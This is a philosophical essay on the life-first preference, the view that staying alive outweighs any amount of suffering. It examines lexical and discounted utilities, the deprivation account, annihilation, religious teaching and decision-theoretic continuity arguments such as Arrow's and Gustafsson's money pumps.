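In Lee's formula, the value of life itself levels off while suffering keeps adding up at the full rate, so a bad life always stops being worth living if it lasts long enough. A defender can avoid this result by discounting both at the same rate, as did the agent who assigned a disutility to each year of being dead.

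If each year of being alive has value v, each year of agony has disvalue a, and both are discounted at 3 per cent a year from birth, then the length of the agony makes no difference, as with that agent, and a life in agony is worth living if v is greater than a. The 100,000-year life is no longer a problem, and neither is Eternity, which is worth about 33.3v. If the contents of an excellent year are worth g, Paradise is worth about 29.6(v + g), so it is better than Eternity whenever g is more than about an eighth of v.

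The defender still has to accept that a short life containing nothing but agony is worth living. The defender must now also accept that, at this rate, pain at 80 is only about a sixth as bad for a person as the same pain at 20. It is hard to believe that the pain is less bad for the person who feels it at 80, even if an agent looking ahead might well care less about distant pain.

A finite v, like a finite yearly disutility of being dead, can't guarantee that life outweighs suffering if agony can intensify without limit. Life itself would then have to be superior to suffering, meaning that some amount of life outweighs any amount of suffering.

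### If life is superior to its contents

Lee considers the reverse idea, that life itself is inferior to everything in it. Paradise would then be better than Eternity, and Swift Hell would not be worth living. But a single pinprick would outweigh any amount of life, which makes the value of life itself too small to matter. He doesn't consider life being superior to its contents, which his real-valued sums can't represent. Lexical pairs can represent it, with the value of life itself on the left and the value of its contents on the right.

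Much then depends on whether the left-hand number grows with the length of the life. If every life has the same left-hand number, only their contents can make one better than another, and Paradise beats Eternity. Any life, even the worst Swift Hell, is still better than none. But in this version life itself gives nobody a reason to stay alive, because a person who has lived for a day already has its full value. Twenty more years of agony would only make the contents worse. This version would support the claim that existing in agony is better than never existing, but the life-first preference is about whether to go on living.

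If the left-hand number grows with length, however slowly, every extra year counts for more than anything the year contains. This justifies the life-first preference, but its defender must then accept that Eternity is better than Paradise and that Swift Hell is worth living however bad it is, two results Lee thought nobody would accept. A life of unbroken agony lasting ten years and one minute would also be better than ten years of perfect happiness. Having the left-hand number level off doesn't help, because even a tiny difference in it is still decisive.

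The table compares these views. The last column concerns someone who could die now or die later after a further period of agony.

| Value of life itself | Is Eternity better than Paradise? | Can a life of pure agony be worth living? | Is further agony always better than dying now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to length | Yes | If v is greater than a | If v is greater than a |
| The same for every life | No | If it is short enough | No |
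| Levels off, but suffering doesn't | Depends on c and n | If it is short or mild enough | No |
| Discounted together with suffering | No, if g is large enough | If v is greater than a | If v is greater than a |
| Superior, the same for every life | No | Always | No |
| Superior, grows with length | Yes | Always | Yes |

A defender might claim that life is superior to the bads in it but not to the goods. Life and goods would then share the left-hand number, and only suffering would go on the right. Ten happy years would again be better than ten years and a minute of agony. But any good, however small, would outweigh any amount of suffering, so one extra ice cream would be worth a century of torture. To avoid this, the defender would have to put small goods on the right with the suffering, keep only great ones on the left, and explain where the line falls.

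Someone could also say that the value of life and the value of its contents cannot be compared. Lee points out that this view blocks his argument but leaves no basis for saying that a bad life is worth living. It would also leave no basis for saying that twenty years of agony are better than death.

So a finite value of life itself can support the claim that any length of a *given* agony is better for a person than death, without absurd implications. Extending the claim to every intensity requires superiority, which implies that ten years and a minute of torture are better than ten years of happiness. This is harder to believe than any of these arguments for the value of life itself.

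### The infinite worth of a person

In *How Valuable Could a Person Be?* (2020), Joshua Rasmussen and Andrew Bailey give a different argument for infinite value, starting from the conviction that all persons are extremely and equally valuable. If their shared value were finite, it would have to be some particular amount, and 10 seems as arbitrary as 10,000,000. They think infinite value would make the equality much less surprising.

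Their other argument starts from the fact that some people are more useful than others, as a lung specialist is during a pandemic. Suppose everyone has the same value for their own sake, and a person's overall value is that value plus their usefulness. People can then be equal overall only if the value they have for their own sake is infinite, so that adding different amounts of usefulness makes no difference.

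Durham and Pruss, in *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, object that this way of making people equal also assigns equal value to outcomes that should differ. If infinity plus anything is still infinity, ten thousand people are worth no more than ten, and a nuclear war that left one survivor would destroy no value. A lifeguard would have no reason to prefer a 99 per cent chance of saving ten swimmers to a 1 per cent chance of saving one. These are the same ties that arise when death has a utility of minus infinity, and Durham and Pruss remove them in the same way, with hyperreal numbers. But an infinite hyperreal number gets bigger when a positive number is added to it, so people who differ in usefulness are only approximately equal in value, and the argument from usefulness no longer works.

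Even if every person is infinitely valuable, it doesn't follow that staying alive is infinitely good *for* them. Durham and Pruss give Monet's *Woman with a Parasol* as an example of something valuable for its own sake. Burning it would be a terrible loss, but not a misfortune for the painting. Unlike a painting, a person can be harmed by what happens while they exist, and their great value is at least as good a reason to relieve their agony as to prolong their life. This value also doesn't seem to grow with time, since a person with a week to live is supposed to be worth as much as a newborn.

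### What death takes away

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because only experiences are good or bad and the dead have none. Many philosophers reply with the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for a person because of the good life it prevents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the underlying principle in terms of lifetime welfare, the total of the goods and bads in a whole life. An event is bad for someone overall if it makes this total lower than it would otherwise have been.

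Nagel observes that a person's own sense of the future has no built-in limit, so death looks to that person like the cancellation of "indefinitely extensive possible goods". If those goods are infinite, losing them seems to make death infinitely bad.

But the account measures the loss by what the person would actually have had. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman called Hilda dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five of suffering, her death is bad for her. If she would have fared badly for 25 years and had only five better ones at the end, her death is good for her overall. The same reasoning explains why an anaesthetic is good for a patient during surgery, although it takes away experience. When the future contains nothing but agony, the deprivation account therefore counts against the life-first preference, and more strongly the longer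 the agony lasts. (Philosophers can stipulate what Hilda's future holds. People in despair cannot know theirs, and are often wrong about it.)

Almost anyone would think the agony worth enduring if an endless happy life followed it, but the standard choice rules out any such compensation.

The deprivation account better supports the life-first agent if welfare consists in getting what one wants. A woman who wants above all to stay alive then gains something from every further day, however painful. Her preference for living helps to make living better for her, so long as her desire to live counts for more than her desire for the pain to stop. Lee similarly suggests that when people call a bad life worth living, the life they have in mind may not have bad contents after all. But this support comes from the woman's desire and not from life itself, so it gives no reason to anyone who lacks that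 desire and would disappear if she lost it.

Nagel also suspected that deprivation does not fully explain why death is bad. In a footnote, he describes Robert Nozick's idea that people might grow from spores that had existed indefinitely long before they hatched. If someone discovered how to hatch the spores early, a person born at the usual time would have missed thousands of years of life. Nagel thinks that they might regret this, but not in the way that many people dread death. He concludes that the deprivation account leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness.

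### Annihilation as a separate evil

Benatar thinks death is bad partly because it annihilates the person who dies. On his view, people have an interest in the goods that more life would bring and a separate interest in continuing to exist, which death thwarts. This separate interest explains why death can seem bad even for someone with no good life left to lose. It also lets Benatar hold that never being born would have been better, but that people who have been born usually have reason to go on living.

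That combination is useful to a life-first agent. If the badness lies in ceasing to exist, it cannot affect someone who has never existed. The agent can therefore agree with Lee that Swift Hell is not worth starting and still hold that a person already in it is better off going on. Holding both views is harder for an agent who relies on the positive value of life itself.

Benatar thinks annihilation is very bad, but unlike the life-first agent, he thinks some suffering is worse. On his view, someone facing unbearable suffering can appropriately welcome death, all things considered, while regretting that annihilation is the only way out.

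In *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, Travis Timmerman argues that annihilation isn't bad at all. He imagines Diego, who has cancer and whose future holds nothing good. Diego can die painlessly now, or suffer for a while and then exist forever at a welfare level of zero. Timmerman stipulates that the suffering is slightly less bad than annihilation, however bad annihilation is. If annihilation is bad in itself, Diego should choose to suffer. Timmerman finds this clearly mistaken, because Diego would gain nothing from the suffering except existence.

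In one version of the case, Diego spends eternity in a coma. Few people would suffer for that, and Nagel would agree with them because he gives no value to mere survival, so the better test is the version in which Diego stays conscious and has neutral experiences. Timmerman suspects, but isn't certain, that people without a theory to defend would still choose death. A life-first agent would not, and the example gives them little reason to change their mind because it relies on an intuition they reject.

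Timmerman's second argument is against anyone who thinks that annihilation is less bad the later it comes. If postponing annihilation by a week is worth a millisecond of intense pain, and Diego accepts this trade every week for ever, he suffers an infinite amount of pain to avoid annihilation, which Timmerman calls absurd. But the pain accumulates slowly. It adds up to about 52 seconds after a thousand years and about fourteen and a half hours after a million, far less than many people suffer in an ordinary lifetime. Diego's life is unattractive because it contains nothing besides this pain.

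Benatar could say that postponing annihilation matters less and less, which would limit the pain worth enduring. Timmerman thinks this is ad hoc, and objects that *some* pain would still be worth enduring merely to exist. The only lexical priority he considers makes annihilation bad, but less bad than even a pinprick. As he says, annihilation would then be too trivial to explain why anyone dreads death. A life-first agent needs the opposite priority, which avoids this objection but not his general doubts about lexical priority. If the agent extends that priority to endless suffering, Timmerman's remark that an eternity of agony is clearly worse than annihilation also applies.

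The main weakness of Benatar's view as support for the life-first preference is that it doesn't determine how bad annihilation is. An interest in continuing to exist could be strong enough to justify enduring a century of torture, or only a headache. Someone who says it outweighs all finite suffering has restated the preference as a claim about welfare and still has to argue for it.

### Augustine on the wretched

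Augustine, the bishop and theologian who died in 430, tried to defend a similar view by appealing to what people want. In the third book of *On Free Choice of the Will*, he imagines someone who says they would rather not exist than be unhappy. He replies that they are lying, since they are unhappy now and yet don't want to die. In *City of God* (book XI, chapter 27), he is sure that even the most miserable people, if given the choice, would joyfully choose to live for ever in their present misery rather than cease to exist. He adds that animals, from huge serpents down to the smallest worms, do everything they can to avoid destruction.

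Augustine's reply to the unhappy person shows at most that their present misery isn't enough to make them prefer death, which leaves open whether some greater misery would be. He anticipates the objection that people stay alive because they fear something worse after death, but his answer relies on God's justice, so it will persuade only those who already believe in that justice. He gives only his own answer to the offer of endless misery, and Io in *Prometheus Bound* would have given a different one.

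Natural selection, which Augustine could not have known about, explains why animals try to stay alive. Creatures that struggle to survive leave more descendants, whether or not survival is good for them. We should therefore expect a universal fear of death even if some lives are not worth living.

Augustine also argues in *On Free Choice* that nobody can rationally choose not to exist, because someone who chooses must choose something, and non-existence is nothing. The same reasoning would rule out choosing to have no headache, yet a person can prefer that without choosing an object called "no headache". And if non-existence could not be compared with anything because it is nothing, it could not be *worse* than misery either, and the life-first preference would make no sense.

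His most perceptive suggestion is that people who long for death think they want not to exist but really want rest, which only someone who exists can have. Many people who wish to die do seem to want relief, and this is a good reason to look for relief that doesn't require their death. But the suggestion doesn't settle whether death or continued suffering is better when, as in the standard choice, no relief is possible.

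Thomas Aquinas later agreed with Augustine that existence is good in itself, but he didn't conclude that it is better than any misery. The supplement to his *Summa Theologiae*, which his followers compiled from his earlier writings, discusses whether the damned could reasonably prefer not to exist. Aquinas answers that non-existence is never desirable in itself but can be desirable as an end to misery, and he cites the saying in Matthew's Gospel that it would have been better for Jesus's betrayer not to have been born.

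### Jewish law and Catholic teaching

Immanuel Jakobovits, who served as Chief Rabbi in Britain, held that life has infinite value, so a second of it is worth exactly as much as seventy years, because any fraction of infinity is still infinite. The rabbi and legal scholar J. David Bleich likewise writes that every moment of human life has infinite value.

Bleich cites a passage in the Talmud to support the view that a painful life can be better than death. In it, a woman who has committed adultery undergoes the biblical ordeal of the bitter waters. If she has some merit, she declines slowly instead of dying at once. Because the delay counts as a reward under the law, Bleich infers that life with suffering is preferable to death. The passage is an unusually direct statement about what is good for a person, but it covers only one kind of case and does not mention unlimited suffering.

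Taken literally, Jakobovits's arithmetic makes a second of life worth as much as seventy years, so a patient has no reason to prefer the seventy years. Jewish law does not work this way in practice. The Talmud allows a patient who will soon die to risk the little time they have left for the chance of a cure, which makes sense only if a long life is worth more than a short one. The doctrine is easier to understand as a rule about how to treat people. A doctor may not neglect a dying patient just because they have only an hour left, and nobody may kill one person because another has more years ahead.

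People can accept a rule of this kind without believing that more life is always better for the patient. In the Talmud, Rabbi Judah the Prince's students pray for him to live, but his servant sees how much he is suffering and prays for him to die. The medieval commentator Nissim of Gerona concluded that it is sometimes right to pray for a sick person to die. Bleich accepts that people may pray for this, but holds that they must keep treating the patient. Other authorities are less strict about treatment. Moshe Feinstein, a leading twentieth-century authority, ruled that doctors need not prolong a dying patient's life if this would only prolong their pain.

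Jewish law sets aside nearly every other commandment to save a life, but it requires a person to die rather than commit murder, idolatry or certain sexual offences. So an authority who ranks life above suffering is not ranking it above everything else.

Catholic teaching holds that people are stewards, not owners, of the life God gives them, and so forbids suicide. But it does not require them to stay alive as long as possible. The Vatican's *Declaration on Euthanasia* (1980) permits patients close to death to refuse treatment that would only prolong their lives in a precarious and burdensome way. Pope John Paul II wrote in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995) that the life of the body in its earthly state is not an absolute good for a believer. A Catholic patient may therefore refuse an exhausting treatment partly because of the suffering it involves, knowing that they will die sooner.

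In 1957, Pope Pius XII told a meeting of doctors that they may give a dying patient drugs to relieve pain even if the drugs might shorten the patient's life, provided that nobody intends the death and there is no other way to relieve the pain. A patient who takes such drugs accepts an added risk of dying sooner to relieve a finite amount of pain. An agent with the life-first preference under risk would never do this.

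## Whether a rational agent must accept some small risk of death

The life-first preference under risk violates only continuity, which requires an agent to accept some risk of death, perhaps an extremely small one, to escape twenty years of agony. If rationality requires continuity, then the preference is irrational, even though lexical or hyperreal utilities can represent it.

### Five cents, two cents and death

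Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who developed expected utility theory, pointed out that most people prefer five cents to two cents, and two cents to death. By continuity, they should then prefer five cents with a low enough probability of death to two cents for certain. Arrow conceded that this may sound "outrageous at first blush", as Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011) recount in *Valuing life*. They calculate how low the probability must be for someone who trades money against risk at $5.5 million per death prevented, a figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency. This person should accept a risk of about one in 183 million for an extra three cents.

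The standard reply is that people take small risks of death every day. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson gives the example of someone who crosses a street, realises they dropped a £5 note on the other side, and goes back for it although a car might kill them. But this shows only that many people accept such risks. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, ask whether a person who refused would be unreasonable, and what other people do can't settle that. Stefánsson also notes that the person who goes back for the money may not even think of the danger.

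Someone who insists that no sum of money is worth any risk of death, but crosses the road for a bargain after considering the traffic, has misdescribed their own preferences. The reply works against that person, but not against someone who refuses to cross.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also discuss a harder objection. Someone who keeps refusing microscopic risks for small gains may, in the long run, forgo a very large gain to avoid a total risk that is still very small. They answer that a single decision can be reasonable even if a policy of always deciding that way would not be. A life-first agent can't use this answer, because the agent's preference under risk is such a policy. Suppose the agent gets a million separate chances to escape a day of agony, each with a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. By refusing them all, the agent suffers for about 2,700 years to avoid a total risk of one in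 a million. The agent would also refuse the whole package if it were offered at once, so the repeated refusals don't reveal any inconsistency, though they do show how much suffering the preference can require.

### One lethal pill in a billion

Arrow's example involves trivial sums, so Chanel and Chichilnisky report an experiment with a bigger prize. In February 1998, the members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an email asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was lethal. Anyone who swallowed a pill and survived would get a million francs, or 152,450 euros, tax-free. Of the 64 people who answered, 33 refused. In January 2009, the centre's members got the same question, and 77 of 120 refused.

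In expected utility theory, someone who refuses a one-in-a-billion risk of death for 152,450 euros seems to value their life at more than 152 trillion euros, about seven times the world's total output in 1998. Other studies usually find values of a few million dollars. Chanel and Chichilnisky conclude that expected utility theory handles catastrophic outcomes badly.

That conclusion is too strong. Continuity requires only that a person accept *some* sufficiently small risk, so someone who refuses at one in a billion but would accept at one in a trillion satisfies it. The figure of 152 trillion euros is also misleading. A refusal shows only that death is more than a billion times as bad for the person as the prize is good, which can easily be true if the prize is worth almost nothing to them. One subject who switched to refusing in 2009 was by then married with twins, completely happy, and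 wanted nothing more. Others said that the prize was too small, or that they would have taken the pill if they had been desperately poor. These people would apparently accept some risk of death for enough money.

People also refuse for different reasons than the life-first agent does. Of the 57 people who answered both times, 12 switched from accepting to refusing and 3 switched the other way. Nine of these 15 had had a child in between. One of them explained that even a tiny extra risk might have painful consequences for the children. A parent can refuse the pill for this reason without caring much about their own survival.

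A rival explanation is that the subjects ignored the probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky themselves suggest that the refusers may have focused on the frightening event and not on what one chance in a billion means. They cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on "probability neglect", the tendency to react strongly to a vivid danger however unlikely it is. They doubt that the subjects misunderstood the number, because 84 per cent had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. But people can understand a number and still not use it when they imagine being poisoned.

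Probability neglect and the life-first preference both lead to refusal, but they are different. A life-first agent cares a great deal whether the jar holds one lethal pill or two, because the second pill doubles the risk, while someone who neglects probability may react to both jars in the same way. The experiment used only one probability, so it can't distinguish between them. One subject switched from refusing to accepting because they took much bigger risks in everyday life for smaller rewards. This reasoning is the standard reply to Arrow's example. For this person at least, the refusal was apparently an initial reaction that they gave up on reflection.

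### Chichilnisky's replacement for Arrow's axiom

If the refusers were thinking clearly, a theory of rational choice should perhaps make room for them. Arrow's version of continuity, which he called Monotone Continuity, says that if an agent prefers one action to another, changing the outcomes in a sufficiently improbable event doesn't alter that preference. Chichilnisky (2009), in *The topology of fear*, proves that a ranking of lotteries satisfies this axiom exactly when it is insensitive to rare events, however catastrophic they are. She replaces it with three axioms of her own:

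- The ranking is linear and continuous. Two lotteries count as close only if their outcomes are close in practically every state of the world, including very improbable ones.
- The ranking is sensitive to rare events. For at least some pairs of lotteries, changing what happens in an event can reverse the preference no matter how improbable the event is.
- The ranking is sensitive to frequent events, so rare ones don't decide everything.

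Rankings that satisfy all three axioms are weighted averages of an ordinary expected utility and a term that depends only on rare or extreme events. Chanel and Chichilnisky say that, with a finite number of options, the result resembles a mixture of maximising expected utility and avoiding the worst possible outcome.

We can apply a simple version of this mixture to the surgeon's patient. Let s years of agony have a utility of −s/(s+1) and death a utility of −2, and suppose the patient scores each option by averaging its expected utility with the utility of its worst outcome. (Strictly, this average isn't linear, so it only illustrates the idea.) If refusing the operation carries no risk of death, its score is −s/(s+1), which is always above −1. An operation with a risk r of death has an expected utility of −2r and a worst outcome of −2, so its score is −1 − r, which is always below −1. The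 patient therefore refuses any operation that carries a risk of death, however small the risk and however long the finite agony it would prevent, even though all the utilities are finite.

However, this works only if refusing is perfectly safe. If the patient has even a one-in-a-billion chance of dying without the operation, death is the worst outcome of both options, and the agent compares the options' expected utilities. They will then accept a risk of almost 25 per cent to escape one year of agony. Real people always have some chance of dying, so an agent who followed this rule would behave much like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. The rule explains the refusals in the pill experiment only if the subjects thought they were perfectly safe unless they took the pill.

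Chanel and Chichilnisky also don't want to rule out every exchange of risk for relief. On their view, perhaps no probability of death is low enough to accept for one cent, but some probability may be low enough to accept for a billion dollars or a cure for cancer. Many people think something close to this, but it differs from the life-first preference under risk.

### Almost a money pump

A money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a professor who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the professor likes better, and after three swaps the professor has the original contract back and is $60 poorer. Gustafsson gives more careful arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity,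 he finds only an argument that is *almost* a money pump.

He describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for a chance of the second bar. His argument has four steps:

1. This person prefers two bars to one by some margin. So there is a small fixed price they could pay for two bars and still be better off than with one.
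2. They prefer one bar for certain to every gamble between two bars and death. By transitivity, they also prefer two bars minus the price to every such gamble.
3. Suppose they hold a gamble that almost certainly gives them two bars but might kill them. An exploiter offers to exchange it for two bars for certain, at the fixed price, and they accept.
4. The exploiter can repeat the trick with a smaller risk of death, and then with a still smaller one. The price stays the same, although what the person buys gets closer and closer to what they already had.

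Gustafsson calls this the Lexi-Pessimist Pump. Unlike the professor, the person gets something for their money, the removal of a small risk of death, so they don't violate Gustafsson's basic principle that a rational agent never pays for what they could have kept for free. He needs a stronger principle, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. Roughly, a rational agent doesn't pay a fixed price for a trade that is arbitrarily likely to leave them with exactly what they would have had anyway, minus the price. Gustafsson admits that this may be less plausible than the basic principle, but he still finds it compelling.

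An ordinary money pump can't show that a rational agent must accept some small risk of death. In a footnote, Gustafsson describes a rule called Stochastic Leximin, which minimises the chance of the worst outcome, then breaks ties by minimising the chance of the second worst, and so on. The rule violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and an agent who follows it can't be pumped into a sure loss. Neither can a life-first agent with lexical utilities. Because their preferences satisfy independence, the plan that looks best at the start still looks best at every later stage, so they never end up with a worse version of something they could have kept.

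An agent that puts avoiding death above avoiding any finite suffering would accept a year of agony to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. If a trillion such agents each did this, they would suffer for a trillion years in total and prevent about one death.

Gustafsson also describes the mirror image, the Lexi-Optimist Pump, in which an agent accepts a fixed loss for an arbitrarily small chance of something wonderful. The life-first agent is vulnerable to this pump too. If they were otherwise certain to die peacefully today, they would go through a year of torture for a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving it. Independence requires them to treat raising the chance of survival from zero to one in a trillion the same as removing the last trillionth of risk from a safe life. Provided that a year of torture counts the same whether or not the person survives it, someone who would accept the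 torture in the first case must also accept it in the second. The first choice may still seem easier to sympathise with, since it resembles that of Lehmann's dying patient, who wants surgery at any chance of success.

### The premise a life-first agent can reject

Gustafsson's argument for continuity relies on completeness, transitivity, independence, Limit Unexploitability, and the principle that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay some small amount for it. The life-first agent can accept all of these except Limit Unexploitability.

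Two other responses to the argument are less promising. One is to be resolute, sticking to a plan even when a later offer looks tempting. People often respond to money pumps this way, but it doesn't help here because the Lexi-Pessimist Pump needs only one trade, which the agent wants to make from the start. The other is to say that no exploiter could offer risks as small as the argument needs. Gustafsson answers that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to choose irrationally in some possible situation, even one that never comes up.

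The agent has a natural reason to reject Limit Unexploitability, which treats almost certain survival as practically the same as certain survival. For someone who thinks death is infinitely worse than agony, the remaining risk of death outweighs everything else in the choice, so giving something up to remove it isn't a sign of confusion.

Gustafsson responds that such a person should be willing to accept any finite loss, however large, for an arbitrarily small improvement in their chances, which he thinks "seems fanatic". But he concedes in a footnote that infinite differences may justify this behaviour, so he finds the argument compelling only for agents without rationally permissible infinite differences in their preferences. The life-first agent and their critics disagree about whether such differences are permissible, so the argument gives the agent little reason to change their mind.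 It is much stronger against someone who refuses the second candy bar without believing that death is infinitely worse than going without it.

So rejecting the principle means accepting fanaticism. Many people will find that unacceptable, but avoiding fanaticism also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timid theories, which sometimes pass up enormous gains to avoid tiny increases in risk, can make the best choice depend on what happened in remote parts of space and time that nobody can affect. They add that timid theories tend to require implausibly extreme risk aversion and still recommend some long shots. Showing that a preference is fanatical therefore doesn't refute it by itself.

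Still, the life-first agent has a weaker defence than some other fanatics. The dying person who exchanges tickets with the devil ends up with almost no chance of surviving the night, but every trade on the way looked sensible. The life-first agent goes straight from a safe life to a year of agony for the sake of one chance in a trillion, and can't justify that choice by pointing to a series of sensible trades.

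### Temkin's small steps

The philosopher Larry Temkin raised a different worry in 2001, using a series of yearly incomes that starts above a million dollars and falls by one dollar at a time to zero. A small enough risk of losing one dollar seems worth taking for a good chance of gaining one. But a rich person may feel that no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of losing everything. Temkin argued that we can't hold both views if "at least as good as" is transitive and if replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one never changes the lottery's value. Independence implies the second principle. So anyone who keeps both principles and rejects continuity in the extreme case must also reject it for some one-dollar step.

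Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a flaw in Temkin's proof. He assumed that real numbers represent the values of lotteries and that a lottery is worth its expected value, which already guarantees continuity in every case. They give a better proof, which works as follows for five outcomes, from a (the best) to e (the worst). Suppose that b is exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of a and a 10 per cent chance of c, that c is as good as the same gamble between b and d, and that d is as good as the same gamble between c and e. If we replace c in the first gamble with the second gamble, and then d in the second with the third, b is exactly as good as a compound gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of e. With more steps the chance of the worst outcome gets smaller but never reaches zero. This falls slightly short of continuity because the compound gamble can also end in intermediate outcomes.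 But none of its outcomes is better than a, so a person who has b must still be willing to risk disaster for a slight improvement.

If the steps consist of agony, the life-first agent has an easy answer. Any finite series from a painless life to death includes a step from a life with finite agony to death. For this agent that step is infinitely large, so continuity for small steps doesn't apply.

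Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider this solution, with a lexically prior scale on which life counts as 1 and death as 0. They point out that few other things people care about fit a two-valued scale, since most come in degrees. They also object that the slightest difference in the risk of death would still outweigh everything else, which is the same fanaticism as before.

A better series for Temkin shortens a life in steps of a minute, from fifty more years down to dying now. An agent who puts expected length of life first can accept continuity here. They would take a small enough risk of dying now for the chance of one more minute at the end, because they are exchanging life for life. But an agent whose priority is to survive the next twelve months must reject continuity at the deadline. They would accept no risk of dying a minute before it, even for a chance of an extra century afterwards,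 so they value the last minute before the deadline infinitely more than the minute after it.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that continuity can reasonably fail at a small step. Somewhere in Temkin's series, a satisfactory life becomes an unsatisfactory one, and a person might sensibly refuse any risk of crossing that line for a slight improvement. The line is vague, so we can't say which dollar makes the difference. They compare this to the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. They therefore reject continuity for small steps and see no need to give up transitivity. Giving up the rule about replacing equally good prizes wouldn't be enough, because a slightly stronger version of small-step continuity leads to much the same result without that rule.

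This defence doesn't help the agent with the deadline much. People care about the difference between a satisfactory life and an unsatisfactory one, even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. The deadline is exact, but the last minute of an arbitrary twelve months has no special importance.

According to Stefánsson, Jensen also showed in 2012 that, given independence and transitivity, continuity between neighbouring outcomes implies continuity everywhere. Jensen finds Temkin's result unsurprising because Temkin relies on two incompatible ideas about how value adds up, and on either idea alone, one of his principles loses its appeal. For instance, if poverty is just the sum of many lost dollars, a small enough risk of it may well be worth taking for one dollar. But if poverty is bad in a way that no number of trivial losses could be, at least one of the losses leading to it wasn't trivial.

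### A smaller exception for catastrophes

A two-step version of Temkin's argument challenges a very common attitude to death. Many people wouldn't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar, but would accept a one-in-a-million risk for an operation to end twenty years of agony. Suppose they would also accept some tiny chance of those twenty years, say one in ten billion, for the second bar. Since they prefer the operation to the agony, independence implies that they should prefer the same gamble with the operation in place of the agony. They should therefore accept a one-in-ten-quadrillion risk of death for the second bar, which contradicts their refusal to accept any such risk.

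The life-first agent avoids this conclusion by refusing the operation. Anyone who would have the operation must accept some risk of death for candy, refuse every risk of agony for candy, or give up independence. Accepting the risk of death seems most sensible, since one in ten quadrillion is far too small for anyone to notice.

Stefánsson rejects independence on other grounds and replaces it with a weaker trade-off principle, on which a higher probability of a gamble's good outcome can make up for a slightly worse bad outcome. He considers an agent who, under certainty, wants as much as possible of something continuous, such as lifetime income. For this agent, the trade-off principle and continuity between neighbouring outcomes still lead step by step to accepting a risk of catastrophe for the smallest possible improvement. He therefore suggests restricting both principles to outcomes that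 aren't catastrophic, which stops the steps before they reach catastrophe.

For catastrophes he proposes a separate condition, distance continuity, under which the agent accepts some risk of catastrophe if and only if the possible improvement is large enough. In his example, only the worst of ten outcomes is catastrophic, and an improvement must cover at least seven places. The agent would then risk catastrophe to move from third worst to best, but not from fourth worst to best. If death is the worst outcome and twenty years of agony is the second worst, such an agent could have the operation and still refuse to risk death for candy.

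This describes many people better than the life-first preference does, but giving up independence makes the agent vulnerable to a real money pump. Suppose they hold the gamble that gives them a second candy bar and a one-in-ten-billion chance of twenty years of agony. They know that if the agony comes, a surgeon will offer the operation and they will accept. Their gamble therefore contains a tiny risk of death, which they refuse to run for candy. Gustafsson's argument for independence implies that they would pay a small fee now to prevent the surgeon's offer. They end up with the gamble they started with, minus the fee, when they could have kept it for free by turning the surgeon down. Planning to turn the surgeon down would save the fee, but Gustafsson thinks it irrational to follow a plan against one's preference when the time comes.

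Stefánsson also mentions a stricter view, on which someone whose situation is already good enough should not accept any chance of catastrophe for any improvement. He finds this too extreme. The life-first agent goes further, because they refuse the risk even when their situation is terrible. Nobody could get them to pay to keep the surgeon away, because if the agony came they would refuse the operation and endure all twenty years of it.

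## Choosing when every option carries some risk of death

The life-first preference under risk is difficult to apply in practice because no real option is perfectly safe. An agent with this preference considers suffering only when options carry exactly the same chance of death, which they almost never do.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, and supposes that the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone. Most people would go without thinking about the danger. If the headache and the risk were both the driver's own, a life-first agent would stay at home if that were even slightly safer, even if the headache were going to last for twenty years. Putting expected length of life first instead doesn't help much. A driver with forty years left loses about two minutes of expected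 life on such a trip, and on this view no headache is bad enough to justify losing them.

Suppose a surgeon could do a painful procedure equally well with the patient awake, and an anaesthetic would add a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A patient who assigns infinite disutility to death and finite disutility to pain would refuse the anaesthetic, however severe the pain. If the anaesthetic instead made the procedure slightly safer, by keeping the patient still, the same patient would accept it even if it did nothing for the pain.

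Many of the differences that matter to this agent are too small to measure. Reading in bed and reading in a chair must carry slightly different risks of death, from blood clots and falls for example, and the agent should find out which is safer before asking which is more comfortable. Comfort can decide when the evidence is perfectly balanced, as with two aspirins from the same bottle, but even a single news story suggesting that one option is riskier would upset that balance.

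The agent might treat two options as equally risky whenever they can't tell which is safer, and choose the more comfortable one. This is sensible advice for most people, but it doesn't preserve the priority of life over comfort. The agent may be unable to distinguish the risk of A from that of B, or the risk of B from that of C, and still know that C is riskier than A. If B is more comfortable than A, and C more comfortable than B, the agent could move from A to B to C and accept a risk they would have refused in a direct choice between A and C.

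### No risk, certain death only, or a threshold

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every theory with a lexical priority has trouble of this kind. His targets include absolute moral rules, such as never punishing the innocent, and the view that life has infinite value and death is therefore worse than any amount of suffering. He finds only three ways for such a theory to handle an act that would do a lot of good but might violate the priority. It can forbid any risk of a violation, apply the priority only when the violation is certain, or set a threshold of probability below which enough good can justify the risk and above which no amount can.

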